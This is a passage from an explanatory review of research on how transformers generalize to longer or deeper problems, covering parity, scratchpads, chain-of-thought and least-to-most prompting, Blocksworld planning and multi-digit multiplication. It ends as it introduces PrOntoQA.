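"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that about log₂T layers are always enough to process T symbols. The network treats each symbol as an instruction that changes the state, and merges neighbouring instructions into one. In the parity task, "flip" followed by "flip" becomes "leave alone", and "flip" followed by "leave alone" becomes "flip". Each layer doubles the number of symbols that one merged instruction covers, so seven layers can handle 100 symbols.

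For many machines, the number of layers need not grow with length. Parity needs only one layer. If attention gives every earlier position the same weight, it returns the average of the bits, which together with the position gives the number of ones. The second half of the layer, a small network that works on each position separately, then takes the remainder after dividing by 2. One exception is a machine that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. A constant number of layers is not enough for it unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

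The weak point of the parity shortcut is the remainder. Counting works in the same way for any number of ones, but the usual kind of small network has no built-in notion of odd and even. In the construction of Liu and colleagues, it has to store the answer for each count separately, and it needs more units as the strings get longer. (A component that repeats regularly, such as a sine wave, would remove this need.)

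To see whether training finds such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers to simulate 19 machines on sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right. But training was unstable. With eight layers, the best parity run reached 99.7%, while the median run reached only 84.9%.

They then trained parity networks on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proportion moved away from a half. It also dropped on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training, as the counting explanation predicts. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a single state as it reads each symbol, got everything right.

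The networks did worse on low counts of ones than on high counts, which a simple table of counts would not explain. They had to give the running parity after every bit, so in training a low count nearly always came early in a string. In a test string with few ones, the count is still low near the end. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training considerably improved the results on low counts, so the networks had probably tied the count to the position. Liu and colleagues offer counting as one possible explanation, but they did not trace the whole calculation inside a parity network.

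Recent work supports the distinction between counting and taking the remainder. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks on strings of a's and b's: deciding whether a string has more than k a's, and deciding whether its number of a's is even and at most 2k. Transformers generalized almost perfectly to longer strings on the first task but failed on the second even for moderate values of k.

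Their explanation uses C-RASP, a small formal language for computations that transformers can do by counting. The first task takes a single comparison, "the count is greater than k". The second takes a list: the count is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on up to 2k. Zetzsche and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of examples needed to guarantee success, which grows polynomially with k for the comparison and exponentially for the list. An upper limit doesn't prove that parity needs that many examples, but the result fits the experiments and gives a precise sense in which "even" is complicated to express using only comparisons of counts.

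Parity without written steps is still hard. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of handling position. Some of the networks learned to tell whether most bits were ones, even on the longer strings, but none managed parity. Five large pretrained models, with their reasoning switched off, also failed to solve it at 128 bits.

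In a separate experiment with up to 256 bits, the small networks did not even fit their parity training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that training can't find a solution, even though one exists. Hahn and Rofin offer a theoretical explanation. Changing any one bit always changes the parity, but seldom changes which digit is in the majority. In their theory, a network that computes a function this sensitive to its input is also sensitive to small changes in its weights, so good settings of the weights are isolated and hard to reach. The networks of Liu and colleagues learned parity more easily, probably because they were trained on the correct running parity after every bit instead of only the final answer.

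### A scratchpad with a bias towards recent tokens

Liu and colleagues also tried scratchpads, with a different layout from that of Anil and colleagues. They put each state directly after its bit instead of writing all the states after the whole input. With the states in brackets, the string 1 1 0 1 becomes

1 [1] 1 [0] 0 [0] 1 [1]

To write a state, the model needs only the latest bit and the state just before it, which are the last two tokens. But the scratchpad on its own did not improve performance on longer strings. The model can still see all the earlier bits, so it can ignore the states it has written and keep counting ones.

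They then added a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of tokens further back. With both the scratchpad and the bias, a transformer trained on 40-bit strings got everything right at every length tested, up to 128 bits. It also handled strings with any proportion of ones. They didn't expect the bias to help without a scratchpad, because the answer then depends equally on bits at every distance.

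With the same task and the same scratchpad, changing the attention scores led the model to learn a solution that followed the state from step to step instead of one that broke down on longer strings. This is good evidence that written steps do not determine what a model learns from them. It also shows that transformers can learn the procedure.

The bias toward recent tokens gradually reduces attention to other tokens, where Anil and colleagues hid tokens outright, but its usefulness depends on the layout. In Anil and colleagues' format, the required bit is n tokens back, so the bias would draw attention away from it as the string grew. Liu and colleagues could use the bias because they knew which tokens mattered and had put them side by side. Later scratchpads for parity also gain a lot from careful layout. The solution is also slower than the shortcut, because the model has to write T states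 one after another, while the shortcut processes the whole string in one pass.

### Short chains that carried over in 2026

A much newer study seems to contradict the finding that fine-tuning on scratchpads fails. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, to apply a list of operations to a short sequence of Greek letters. The five operations were to reverse the sequence, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. For example, "double, reverse, swap" turns αβ into ααββ, then ββαα, then ααββ.

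They trained the model on short chains, with or without written steps, and tested it on 500 new problems at each length. The table gives the percentage the model got right.

| Chains in training | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
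| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 operations | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

A model trained on problems with at most three operations solved nearly four in five problems with nine operations when it wrote out its steps. Without steps, the result resembles the one from 2022.

The format probably explains part of the difference. Each line of the solution repeats the current sequence and the remaining operations, then gives the new sequence and the shortened list of operations. After six of nine operations, the next line looks like the start of a three-operation problem, so the model never has to go back to the original question to find its place. The LaMDA models had to do that for every bit.

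Liang and colleagues tested this by removing the current input and the remaining operations from the written steps. Average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on problems with seven operations, and from 96.9% to 95.6% on problems with three. Repeating this state therefore helped much more on long problems, as expected if the main difficulty is finding the next operation.

But even the reduced format did far better than the LaMDA scratchpads, so other differences must matter too. The longest test here had nine steps, compared with 40 for parity. Liang and colleagues also included one worked example in the test prompt, and without it the accuracy of the model trained on three operations fell from 88.9% to 82.5% on problems with seven.

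The model's earlier training may matter even more. With only a tenth of the three-operation data, about 166 problems, Qwen3-4B still solved 91.9% of problems with three operations and 58.7% of those with seven. Corrupting a fifth of the steps in the training data had no clear effect. Plausibly, the model could already reverse a list or swap letters and mainly had to learn the layout. Anil and colleagues trained on a million parity strings, and their first experiments suggested that starting from a pretrained model was often no better than starting from scratch. No experiment has varied the model, the task and the format separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

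One test is evidence that Qwen3-4B was applying reusable rules. Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so it appeared in training only in single-operation problems. The model still solved 66.7% to 87.1% of the nine-operation problems, depending on which operation they left out. A model that had only memorized sequences of operations could not have done this.

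The rules worked less well on longer problems, however. If each step had a fixed chance of going wrong, a model that solved 99.3% of three-operation problems should have solved about 98% of those with nine, but it solved 79.3%. That implies an error rate of about 2.5% per step on the longer problems, compared with 0.2% on the shorter ones. Some of the increase may simply reflect longer sequences, because "double each letter" makes the sequence twice as long and a longer chain can include it more often.

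Solving longer problems also doesn't prove that a model used the intended procedure. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. It checked whether networks that succeeded on longer problems had passed through the correct intermediate states. Qwen3-4B writes out its intermediate states, so a similar check would be easy, but Liang and colleagues report only whether it solved each problem. It's impossible to tell from their scores whether the extra errors came from handling longer sequences or from choosing the wrong operation.

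## Short worked examples: how far a prompted pattern stretches

A model fine-tuned on thousands of short problems can do very well on them by using a shortcut that fails on longer ones. A prompt has only a handful of examples, so the model has to rely mostly on abilities it already has. In 2022, prompted models did much better than fine-tuned models on longer problems, although their accuracy still fell as the problems got longer.

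### From two steps to four

Wei and colleagues tested longer problems with two tasks. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the coin-flip task, which is the parity task in words, several people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model decides whether the coin is still heads up. The exemplars had two words or two people, and the test problems had up to four. The table gives the percentage of problems that two sizes of PaLM got right with a chain of thought.

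| PaLM model | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 billion weights | 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 72.4 |
| 540 billion weights | 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

When the exemplars showed only answers, the models got none of the longer names right and failed on the longer coin-flip problems too. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains of thought help large enough models generalize to longer problems. Performance did improve with size, the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on parity. But even the largest model got more than a third of the four-word names wrong, and those were only two words longer than the names in the exemplars.

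Wei and colleagues called these "toy tasks" because the exemplars contain a perfect solution structure, and the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols. That is true of two-word names, but with four words the model also has to write more steps than any exemplar shows.

The coin-flip exemplars work by counting the flips and then checking whether the number is odd or even. Fine-tuned transformers seem to learn much the same method for parity and then fail on unfamiliar counts. Counting should be less fragile when it is written out in words, since a large language model's training text presumably includes many statements that 7 is odd.

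The wording of the steps also made a large difference. On two-person problems, a LaMDA model scored 99.6% with steps written by one of the paper's authors, and 77.5% and 71.4% with steps written by two others. Two authors failed to write a working prompt for reversing a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. When a prompted model fails, the prompt may therefore be the cause.

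Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned a T5 model with 11 billion weights on 1,000 two-step problems with written steps. It got 0% of three- and four-word names right, but 86.7% of coin-flip problems with three people and 70.5% with four. When fine-tuned without written steps, the model scored 13.1% on coin flips with three people, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have learned a systematically wrong rule. The zeros on names may reflect the model's size rather than a weakness of fine-tuning, since T5 is about a fiftieth of the size of the largest PaLM, and a PaLM model with 8 billion weights also failed on the longer names when prompted.

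### Building on the previous answer

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the last-letter task to lists of up to 12 words. They compared an ordinary chain of thought with a method they called least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into smaller ones and solves them in order. Both prompts used the same two exemplars, shown here in condensed form:

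| Exemplar | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| think, machine | The last letters are k and e. Joining k, e gives ke. | The last letters are k and e. Joining k, e gives ke. |
| think, machine, learning | The last letters are k, e and g. Joining k, e, g gives keg. | "think, machine" gives ke. The last letter of "learning" is g. Joining ke, g gives keg. |

The prompts differ only in the second exemplar, where the least-to-most version starts from the first exemplar's answer. Programmers would call the first exemplar a base case and the second a recursive step.

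A separate prompt shows the model how to turn a list into a series of shorter lists, each one word longer than the last. The model did this without error for lists of up to 12 words. The model then receives the shorter lists one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", it answers "mn" for the first two words, "mnw" for the first three and "mnwr" for all four.

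A 12-word list becomes 11 questions. In each question after the first, the model finds one new letter and adds it to the string it already has, as in the second exemplar. A longer list adds more questions and lengthens the string the model copies, but no question needs more steps than the exemplars show.

The researchers tested the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 on 500 lists at each length. When the exemplars showed only answers, it got none right. The next table shows the percentage it got right with the other two prompts.

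| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

As the lists got longer, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell faster than a fixed chance of error per word would predict. Increasing the number of worked examples from two to eight helped only a little, and the model still got just 38.4% of the 12-word lists right.

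When the model failed, it had nearly always found the right letters but joined them wrongly. In all five failed chains of thought that the paper prints, the model lists every last letter correctly before making a mistake in joining them. In one, n, e, s, n becomes "ness", a common English ending, so familiarity may have played a part, though one example proves little. Least-to-most prompting had the same weakness to a lesser degree. In a sample of 20 of its failures on 12-word lists, the model dropped or added a letter 19 times and got a last letter wrong once.

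To join the last letters of 12 words, a chain of thought has to collect 12 letters from 12 different sentences in a single step. With least-to-most prompting, the model instead copies a short string and adds one letter at a time, which is easier but still not perfectly reliable. GPT-3 had similar trouble with long additions, where it could lose its place while copying digits.

The gain was much larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, here JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. SCAN's length split puts the shorter action sequences in the training set and the longer ones in the test set. Instead of training, the prompted model was given 14 worked translations. It got 16.7% of the test commands right with answers only, 16.2% with a chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting.

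Least-to-most prompting added eight exemplars that show how to break up a command. "Look around right thrice" becomes "look right", then "look around right", then the full command, so each translation can build on the one before. Two things made the test easier than it might seem. The 14 translations were meant to cover everything SCAN commands can mean, and the model could write repeated actions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded. The chain-of-thought prompt had both advantages too, so they can't explain the gap.

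On the word problems in GSM8K, the advantage nearly disappeared. With one two-step example in the prompt, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.4% overall, and from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems that needed at least five steps. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the remaining problems if a person broke them down first. Most of the difficulty in a word problem is working out the smaller questions, a step that is easy when the task is to process a list of words.

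These results suggest that GPT-3 could carry out a single step fairly reliably, and that its main trouble was managing many steps in one long answer. Least-to-most prompting handles some of that for the model by giving it questions one at a time in a fixed order. It is similar to the tutor that Qian and colleagues used for addition, but it leaves more of the work to the model.

### Variable length template matching

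Anil and colleagues also tried prompting, using a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights. They turned parity into a coin-flip problem and had the model track the state of the coin, whereas Wei and colleagues had it count flips. Each step has a number, a name and the new state, as in "(6) After Tristan flips, coin becomes tails." The exemplars had only three or four flips, yet the model could write correct solutions for problems with 20 flips, and its accuracy at that length was still well above chance.

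This is a far better result than the same researchers got by fine-tuning on parity scratchpads, but the formats were very different. The fine-tuned models wrote only a row of 0s and 1s, while the coin-flip version included numbers and names that marked the model's place. The prompted model may have done better partly because its next step was easier to find.

The model did worse on variable assignment, using the same scratchpad as in the fine-tuning experiments. The coin task has only one state to track, which is always in the previous line, while a program has several variables, and the value the model needs may be many lines back. This could explain the weaker results, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

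Anil and colleagues then combined the two methods by fine-tuning the model on problems preceded by exemplars. On coin flips, this improved accuracy on both short and long problems. Fine-tuning without exemplars improved accuracy only on the shorter problems and reduced it on the longest. On variable assignment, models fine-tuned either way did about equally badly on longer programs.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning can sharpen a skill the model already has, but teaching it a new one brings back the old problems. They checked this with a different style of coin-flip prompt, which the model handled badly before any fine-tuning. As they expected, fine-tuning with exemplars in that style didn't generalize well to longer problems. They called this a hypothesis that needed more careful testing, which is fair because they changed only one prompt on one task.

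They called the prompted model's ability "variable length template matching", meaning that the model picks up the form of a solution from a few short examples and repeats it as many times as a longer problem requires. Once it can do that, it only has to fill in each step correctly.

The phrase "template matching" fits both readings of the written steps. A template that repeats once for each input, with every line worked out from the one before, is a loop, and a loop that applies the right rule each time is an algorithm. But language models are also good at continuing any regular list, and "template matching" is close to what critics mean by a surface pattern. The coin-flip results can't easily separate the two readings because the rule is simple and the blank in each line has only two possible values. A better test would be how the model fills the blanks when the rule is harder or the inputs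 are less familiar. Variable assignment was a small step in that direction, and the model did worse on it.

### Taller stacks of blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on newer models using Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging labelled blocks one at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solution is to put the second block on the first, the third on the second and so on. The worked examples in the prompt had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

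With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems. With a chain-of-thought prompt written for exactly this kind of problem, GPT-4 solved 59.3%, GPT-4-Turbo 40.6% and Claude 3 Opus 24.5%. But accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller. Stechly and colleagues concluded that worked examples had not taught the models a general procedure, and that pattern matching better explained the results.

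They also argued that only very specific prompts help much, but their own figures are less clear. One of their more general prompts showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks. With that prompt, GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the single-stack problems. Claude 3 Opus solved 37.1%, more than it did with the specific prompt.

The paper repeats both of Wei and colleagues' tasks with GPT-4-Turbo. On coin flips, the model made no mistakes with up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps, which is impressive for a prompt with such short examples. It did much worse on last letters. For long lists, its answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the chain of thought had changed only the style of the output. That seems too strong, because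 a model has to process each word to find its last letter. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake, which points to trouble with joining the letters.

A comparison of prompts gives better evidence that the examples weren't teaching GPT-4-Turbo the procedure. The table shows its average accuracy over all lengths.

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4% | 10.0% |
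| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 95.7% | 52.5% |
| Exemplars with correct steps | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Exemplars with incorrect steps | 96.8% | 48.2% |

Prompts with incorrect steps worked almost as well as prompts with correct ones, and so did prompts with no examples. The model evidently knew how to do both tasks already, and the prompt mainly got it to write out the steps. This is evidence against the idea that a few examples can teach a model an algorithm. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model was following an algorithm it had learned in training.

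Stechly and colleagues also used long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 different calculations can come up. All five models they tested got every one of these calculations right separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. They concluded that the failures did not come from accumulating errors and that the model had not learned the algorithm from the examples.

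The first of these conclusions doesn't follow. In a separate calculation such as 3 + 4, the model is given both numbers, while in a long expression it has to find them and put the result back in the right place. It could get this wrong at every step and still add perfectly. GPT-3 made this kind of mistake with the callable programs of Qian and colleagues.

### Planning with newer models

Newer models can solve far larger Blocksworld problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning problems of eight kinds. The 45 Blocksworld problems had 5 to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The two solved examples in the prompt came from other kinds of planning problem. To see how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name in the problems with a random string.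 The table shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, random names | All problems (360) | All problems, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planning program) | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

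Part of the jump after GPT-4.1 probably comes from the written steps. The prompt asked for only the plan, which discourages an ordinary model like GPT-4.1 from working anything out first. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reason at length before they answer, regardless of the prompt. The table therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would have done with a chain of thought.

The random names lowered DeepSeek-R1's score a lot but made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often recognized Blocksworld from the structure of the rules, so familiarity may still have helped its score there. But it never recognized four of the other kinds of problem, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names, so matching familiar words can't explain much of that performance.

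Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini's reasoning and found that in Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal. Stechly and colleagues had to demonstrate this method in their prompt, but Gemini used it without seeing any Blocksworld examples. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a similarly strong result for GPT-5.2, which solved all 48 problems in a Blocksworld set chosen to be hard for conventional planners.

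Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, came closer to the original test of short examples. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld and one solved problem with four blocks and six steps. In one series of tests, the model had to dig a specific block out of one of 12 towers, and the description listed the blocks in a scrambled order. It solved every problem with towers of up to about 150 blocks, some with towers between that height and about 310 blocks, and none with taller towers. The largest problem it solved had roughly 3,700 blocks and took 619 steps. Every correct plan in this series was as short as possible.

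Just beyond the reliable range, the failures look more like slips than a failure to continue the pattern. With towers of about 170 to 470 blocks, Gemini failed on 11 of 16 problems, but nine of the failed plans had the right number of steps. In those nine, it had probably found the right tower and worked out how many blocks to move, then got at least one move wrong. On much taller towers, many of its plans stopped early. One had 55 steps but needed 1,321.

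Across all their tests, Bohnet and colleagues found that successful solutions used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan. They take this steady rate as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. A loop would produce this rate, but so would a repeated template, and they say in a footnote that they can't rule out repetitive pattern application.

Gemini's method worked less well on a harder variant, in which each tower held two of the required blocks and the shortest plan had to switch back and forth between towers. Gemini found valid plans for 18 of 50 such problems, but only five were as short as possible. The other valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer, apparently because the model fell back on a simpler way of clearing the towers. It could follow a familiar procedure for hundreds of steps, but it was much less reliable at adapting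 that procedure when the steps depended on one another in a new way.

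## Deeper compositions: matching familiar fragments

While digging a block out of a tall tower takes many similar moves, multiplying two long numbers takes several kinds of step, some of which combine results from different parts of the calculation. In May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on problems like multiplication. They concluded that the models recognize pieces of calculations from their training data but can't reliably put unfamiliar calculations together.

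### The computation graph of 7 × 49

A computation graph for long multiplication needs only five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, keeping the last digit of a result, carrying the rest, and joining digits together. For 7 × 49, if we leave out additions of zero, the graph has 12 values in five layers:

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The digits of the two numbers |
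| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 6, 8 and 2 | The last digit and the carry of 63, then of 28 |
| 3 | 63, 28 | Each carry joined to its last digit |
| 4 | 343 | 63 plus 28 shifted one place to the left |

The longest paths, such as 9 to 63 to 3 to 63 to 343, follow four arrows, so the reasoning depth is 4. Reasoning width roughly measures how many values a solver has to keep track of at once. It is the largest number of values at the same distance from the inputs. Here, layer 2 has the most values, with four, so the width is 4. Dziri and colleagues also used average parallelism, the number of values divided by the depth, which is 12 / 4 = 3.

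Splitting 63 into 6 and 3 matters in longer problems, though here the solver just joins the digits again. In 37 × 49, the solver would carry the 6 into the next column, where 3 × 9 + 6 = 33. Each extra digit in the first number lengthens this chain of carries and makes the graph deeper, while each extra digit in the second adds a row of working that the solver can do separately, which mostly makes the graph wider.

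### Training up to the edge of a budget

The paper uses two tasks besides multiplication. One is logic grid puzzles, in which a model works out from clues who lives in which house and what each person likes or owns. In one puzzle with three houses, Arnold lives in house 3, Eric loves basketball, and the tennis fan and the soccer fan live next to each other. Eric therefore can't live in the middle house, and Arnold has house 3, so Eric must live in house 1. Each node in the graph is a partly completed table of the houses, and each step fills in whichever cells need the fewest clues.

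The dynamic programming problem asks for the numbers in a list that have the largest sum, with no two of them next to each other in the list. For 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the answer is 3 and 5. The standard method starts at the right-hand end and finds dᵢ, the best total for the part of the list that begins with the number aᵢ:

dᵢ = max(dᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + dᵢ₊₂, 0)

The first option skips aᵢ, the second takes it and skips its neighbour, and the third takes nothing. In the example, the totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A pass from left to right then uses these totals to determine which numbers to take.

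With no fine-tuning and no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all three tasks as the problems grew. Adding worked scratchpads to the prompt helped GPT-4 on most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero on the largest problems.

To test whether the models had lacked training on these tasks, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on nearly all the problems they could afford. The data included about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to 3-by-3 or 4-by-2 digits, 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and 41,000 puzzles with at most four houses and four attributes. This covered most of the possible multiplication and list problems up to those sizes. The fine-tuned models did very well on new problems within the training range, but their accuracy dropped sharply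 on larger ones. The same thing happened when the researchers divided the problems by the depth or width of their graphs.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads that spelled out the graph in words. The multiplication scratchpads covered problems of up to 3 digits by 2 digits. The model was again nearly perfect within the training range but failed on wider and deeper graphs. This result, from a larger model and harder problems, agrees with what Anil and colleagues found for parity.

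The multiplication scratchpad, however, doesn't break the final addition into steps. In the printed example, 35 × 90, the model writes out each digit multiplication and carry, then adds the rows in a single line, "0 + 3150 = 3150". A 4-by-4-digit product has four rows of up to five digits, and the model must shift and add them all in that one line. A model trained on products of at most 3-by-2 digits has never had to add more than two rows. GPT-3 was bad at adding long numbers without written steps, so this addition may cause some of the failures on larger products. It can't explain all of them, because a 4-by-2-digit product still has only two rows.

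Longer training didn't help either. Some networks show grokking, a sudden improvement on new problems long after their scores on familiar ones have levelled off. Dziri and colleagues tested for this by training GPT-3 on multiplication for 420,000 steps without scratchpads (60 passes through the data) and 30,000 steps with them (40 passes). Neither run produced a late improvement on larger products. The runs cost about $50,000 and $40,000, respectively. The researchers suggested that the task might be too difficult for grokking, but couldn't rule out that even more training would produce it. Training on every product of up to 5-by-5 digits would have cost about $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

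They also tested whether GPT-3 failed because of how it splits numbers into tokens. They trained GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million products of up to 4-by-4 digits, with one token per digit. It couldn't solve even the 3-by-3-digit test problems, which were within its training range. This model had not learned multiplication, so the result is weak evidence about why GPT-3 failed on larger problems.

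### Evidence that the models matched fragments

When a model got a product wrong, it often still got the digits at either end right. Dziri and colleagues predicted this by calculating how much some of the input digits reveal about each digit of the answer:

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once the input digits X are known. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so the gain is 1. Their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. The same pairs remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the product's second and second-to-last digits.

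The researchers took the models' partial success as a sign that they had learned these correlations and skipped the full calculation. This is weak evidence, because a model that did long multiplication with occasional slips would show much the same pattern. Long multiplication also computes the last digit of the product from only the last digits of the two numbers, and a slip in a middle column usually leaves the first digit of the product unchanged.

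"Faith and Fate" supports what it calls "linearized subgraph matching" mainly by comparing the test problems with the training data. For each value in a solution, the paper counts how often the exact calculation leading to and including that value appears in the training data. In 7 × 49, the calculation that ends in the carry 6 consists of 7, 9, 63 and 6, and it also appears in many other products. For both multiplication and the list problem, these calculations were significantly more common in the training data when the final answer was correct than when it was wrong.

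A model that looks up familiar pieces would produce this result, but so would other kinds of model. The paper's formal definition takes the pieces from the solution the model wrote. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 64, that step and everything that depends on it will be missing from the training data, which contains only correct calculations. Wrong solutions would therefore contain fewer familiar pieces even if the model had learned the procedure and made random slips. Easier problems could also contain more familiar pieces. For example, a product with several zeros repeats the same simple steps and leaves less room for mistakes.

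A better test would keep problem size constant and withhold particular pieces from training. Liang and colleagues came close by leaving one letter operation out of their longer training chains. Qwen3-4B performed well, but it is very different from GPT-3, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding.

### Wrong steps and right answers

Dziri and colleagues also checked every value in the written solutions and sorted them into four categories. These examples show what each would look like in 7 × 49:

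| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The value and everything behind it are right | 7 × 9 = 63 |
| Local error | The inputs are right but the calculation is wrong | 7 × 9 = 64 |
| Propagation error | The calculation is right but an input is wrong | 64 + 280 = 344 |
| Restoration error | The calculation is wrong but the value is right | 64 + 280 = 343 |

They did this for GPT-4 with exemplars and for GPT-3 after fine-tuning on scratchpads. Nearly all values in the first layers were fully correct, but the proportion fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers inferred that the models had learned single steps, perhaps by memorizing them, but couldn't put them together into a correct solution. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that small errors build up quickly over many steps.

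Propagation errors fit the algorithmic reading rather well. To write 64 + 280 = 344, a model has to take the wrong number it has just written and apply the right rule to it. A model that only recalled the usual continuation would be more likely to write 343. One early slip can also cause a long series of propagation errors, so their greater number doesn't show that the model had special difficulty combining steps.

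Restoration errors are better evidence for the surface-pattern reading, because the correct value can't have come from the step as written. They were common in the puzzles and the list problem. In 4-by-2-digit multiplication, which was not in the scratchpad training data, 82.3% of the model's correct answers had at least one error in the written calculation.

This figure describes only the correct answers, and the model did badly on problems of this size. Suppose that out of 100 solutions, one had no errors, five had an error but still ended in the right answer, and 94 ended in a wrong answer. Five of the six correct answers, or 83%, would contain an error, though the model had departed from its own working to reach the right answer in only 5% of all solutions. The count of errors may also include some harmless differences, since any value that didn't appear in the expected graph counted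 as incorrect.

Dziri and colleagues suggested that the model had seen many products with their answers in its original training text, but few with intermediate steps. That seems doubtful for most 4-by-2-digit products, since there are 810,000 of them. Brown and colleagues had found hardly any of the three-digit additions they tested in GPT-3's training data. The model may instead have worked out some of the answer within its layers. In either case, at least some of the written steps did not determine the answer.

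The researchers acknowledged that they could show only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it, because they had no access to the models' internal activations and couldn't see which tokens the models attended to. They tried several multiplication scratchpads, from brief to very detailed, and kept the one that worked best, but accepted that other ways of writing out the steps might give different results. According to a rival account, which doesn't rely on fragment matching, such failures depend on whether a transformer can express the procedure as a simple program.

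They went further and suggested that generating text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle, which step-by-step solutions can't remove. This is now hard to believe, because the leading models that multiplied 20-digit numbers in Mohsenvand's tests still generate text that way. Whatever stopped GPT-3 at four digits therefore can't be a limit on all such models.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

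Long multiplication has a fixed order of steps, but in a proof several steps may be valid even though only one leads to the conclusion. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test that separates mistakes in carrying out a step from mistakes in choosing it.

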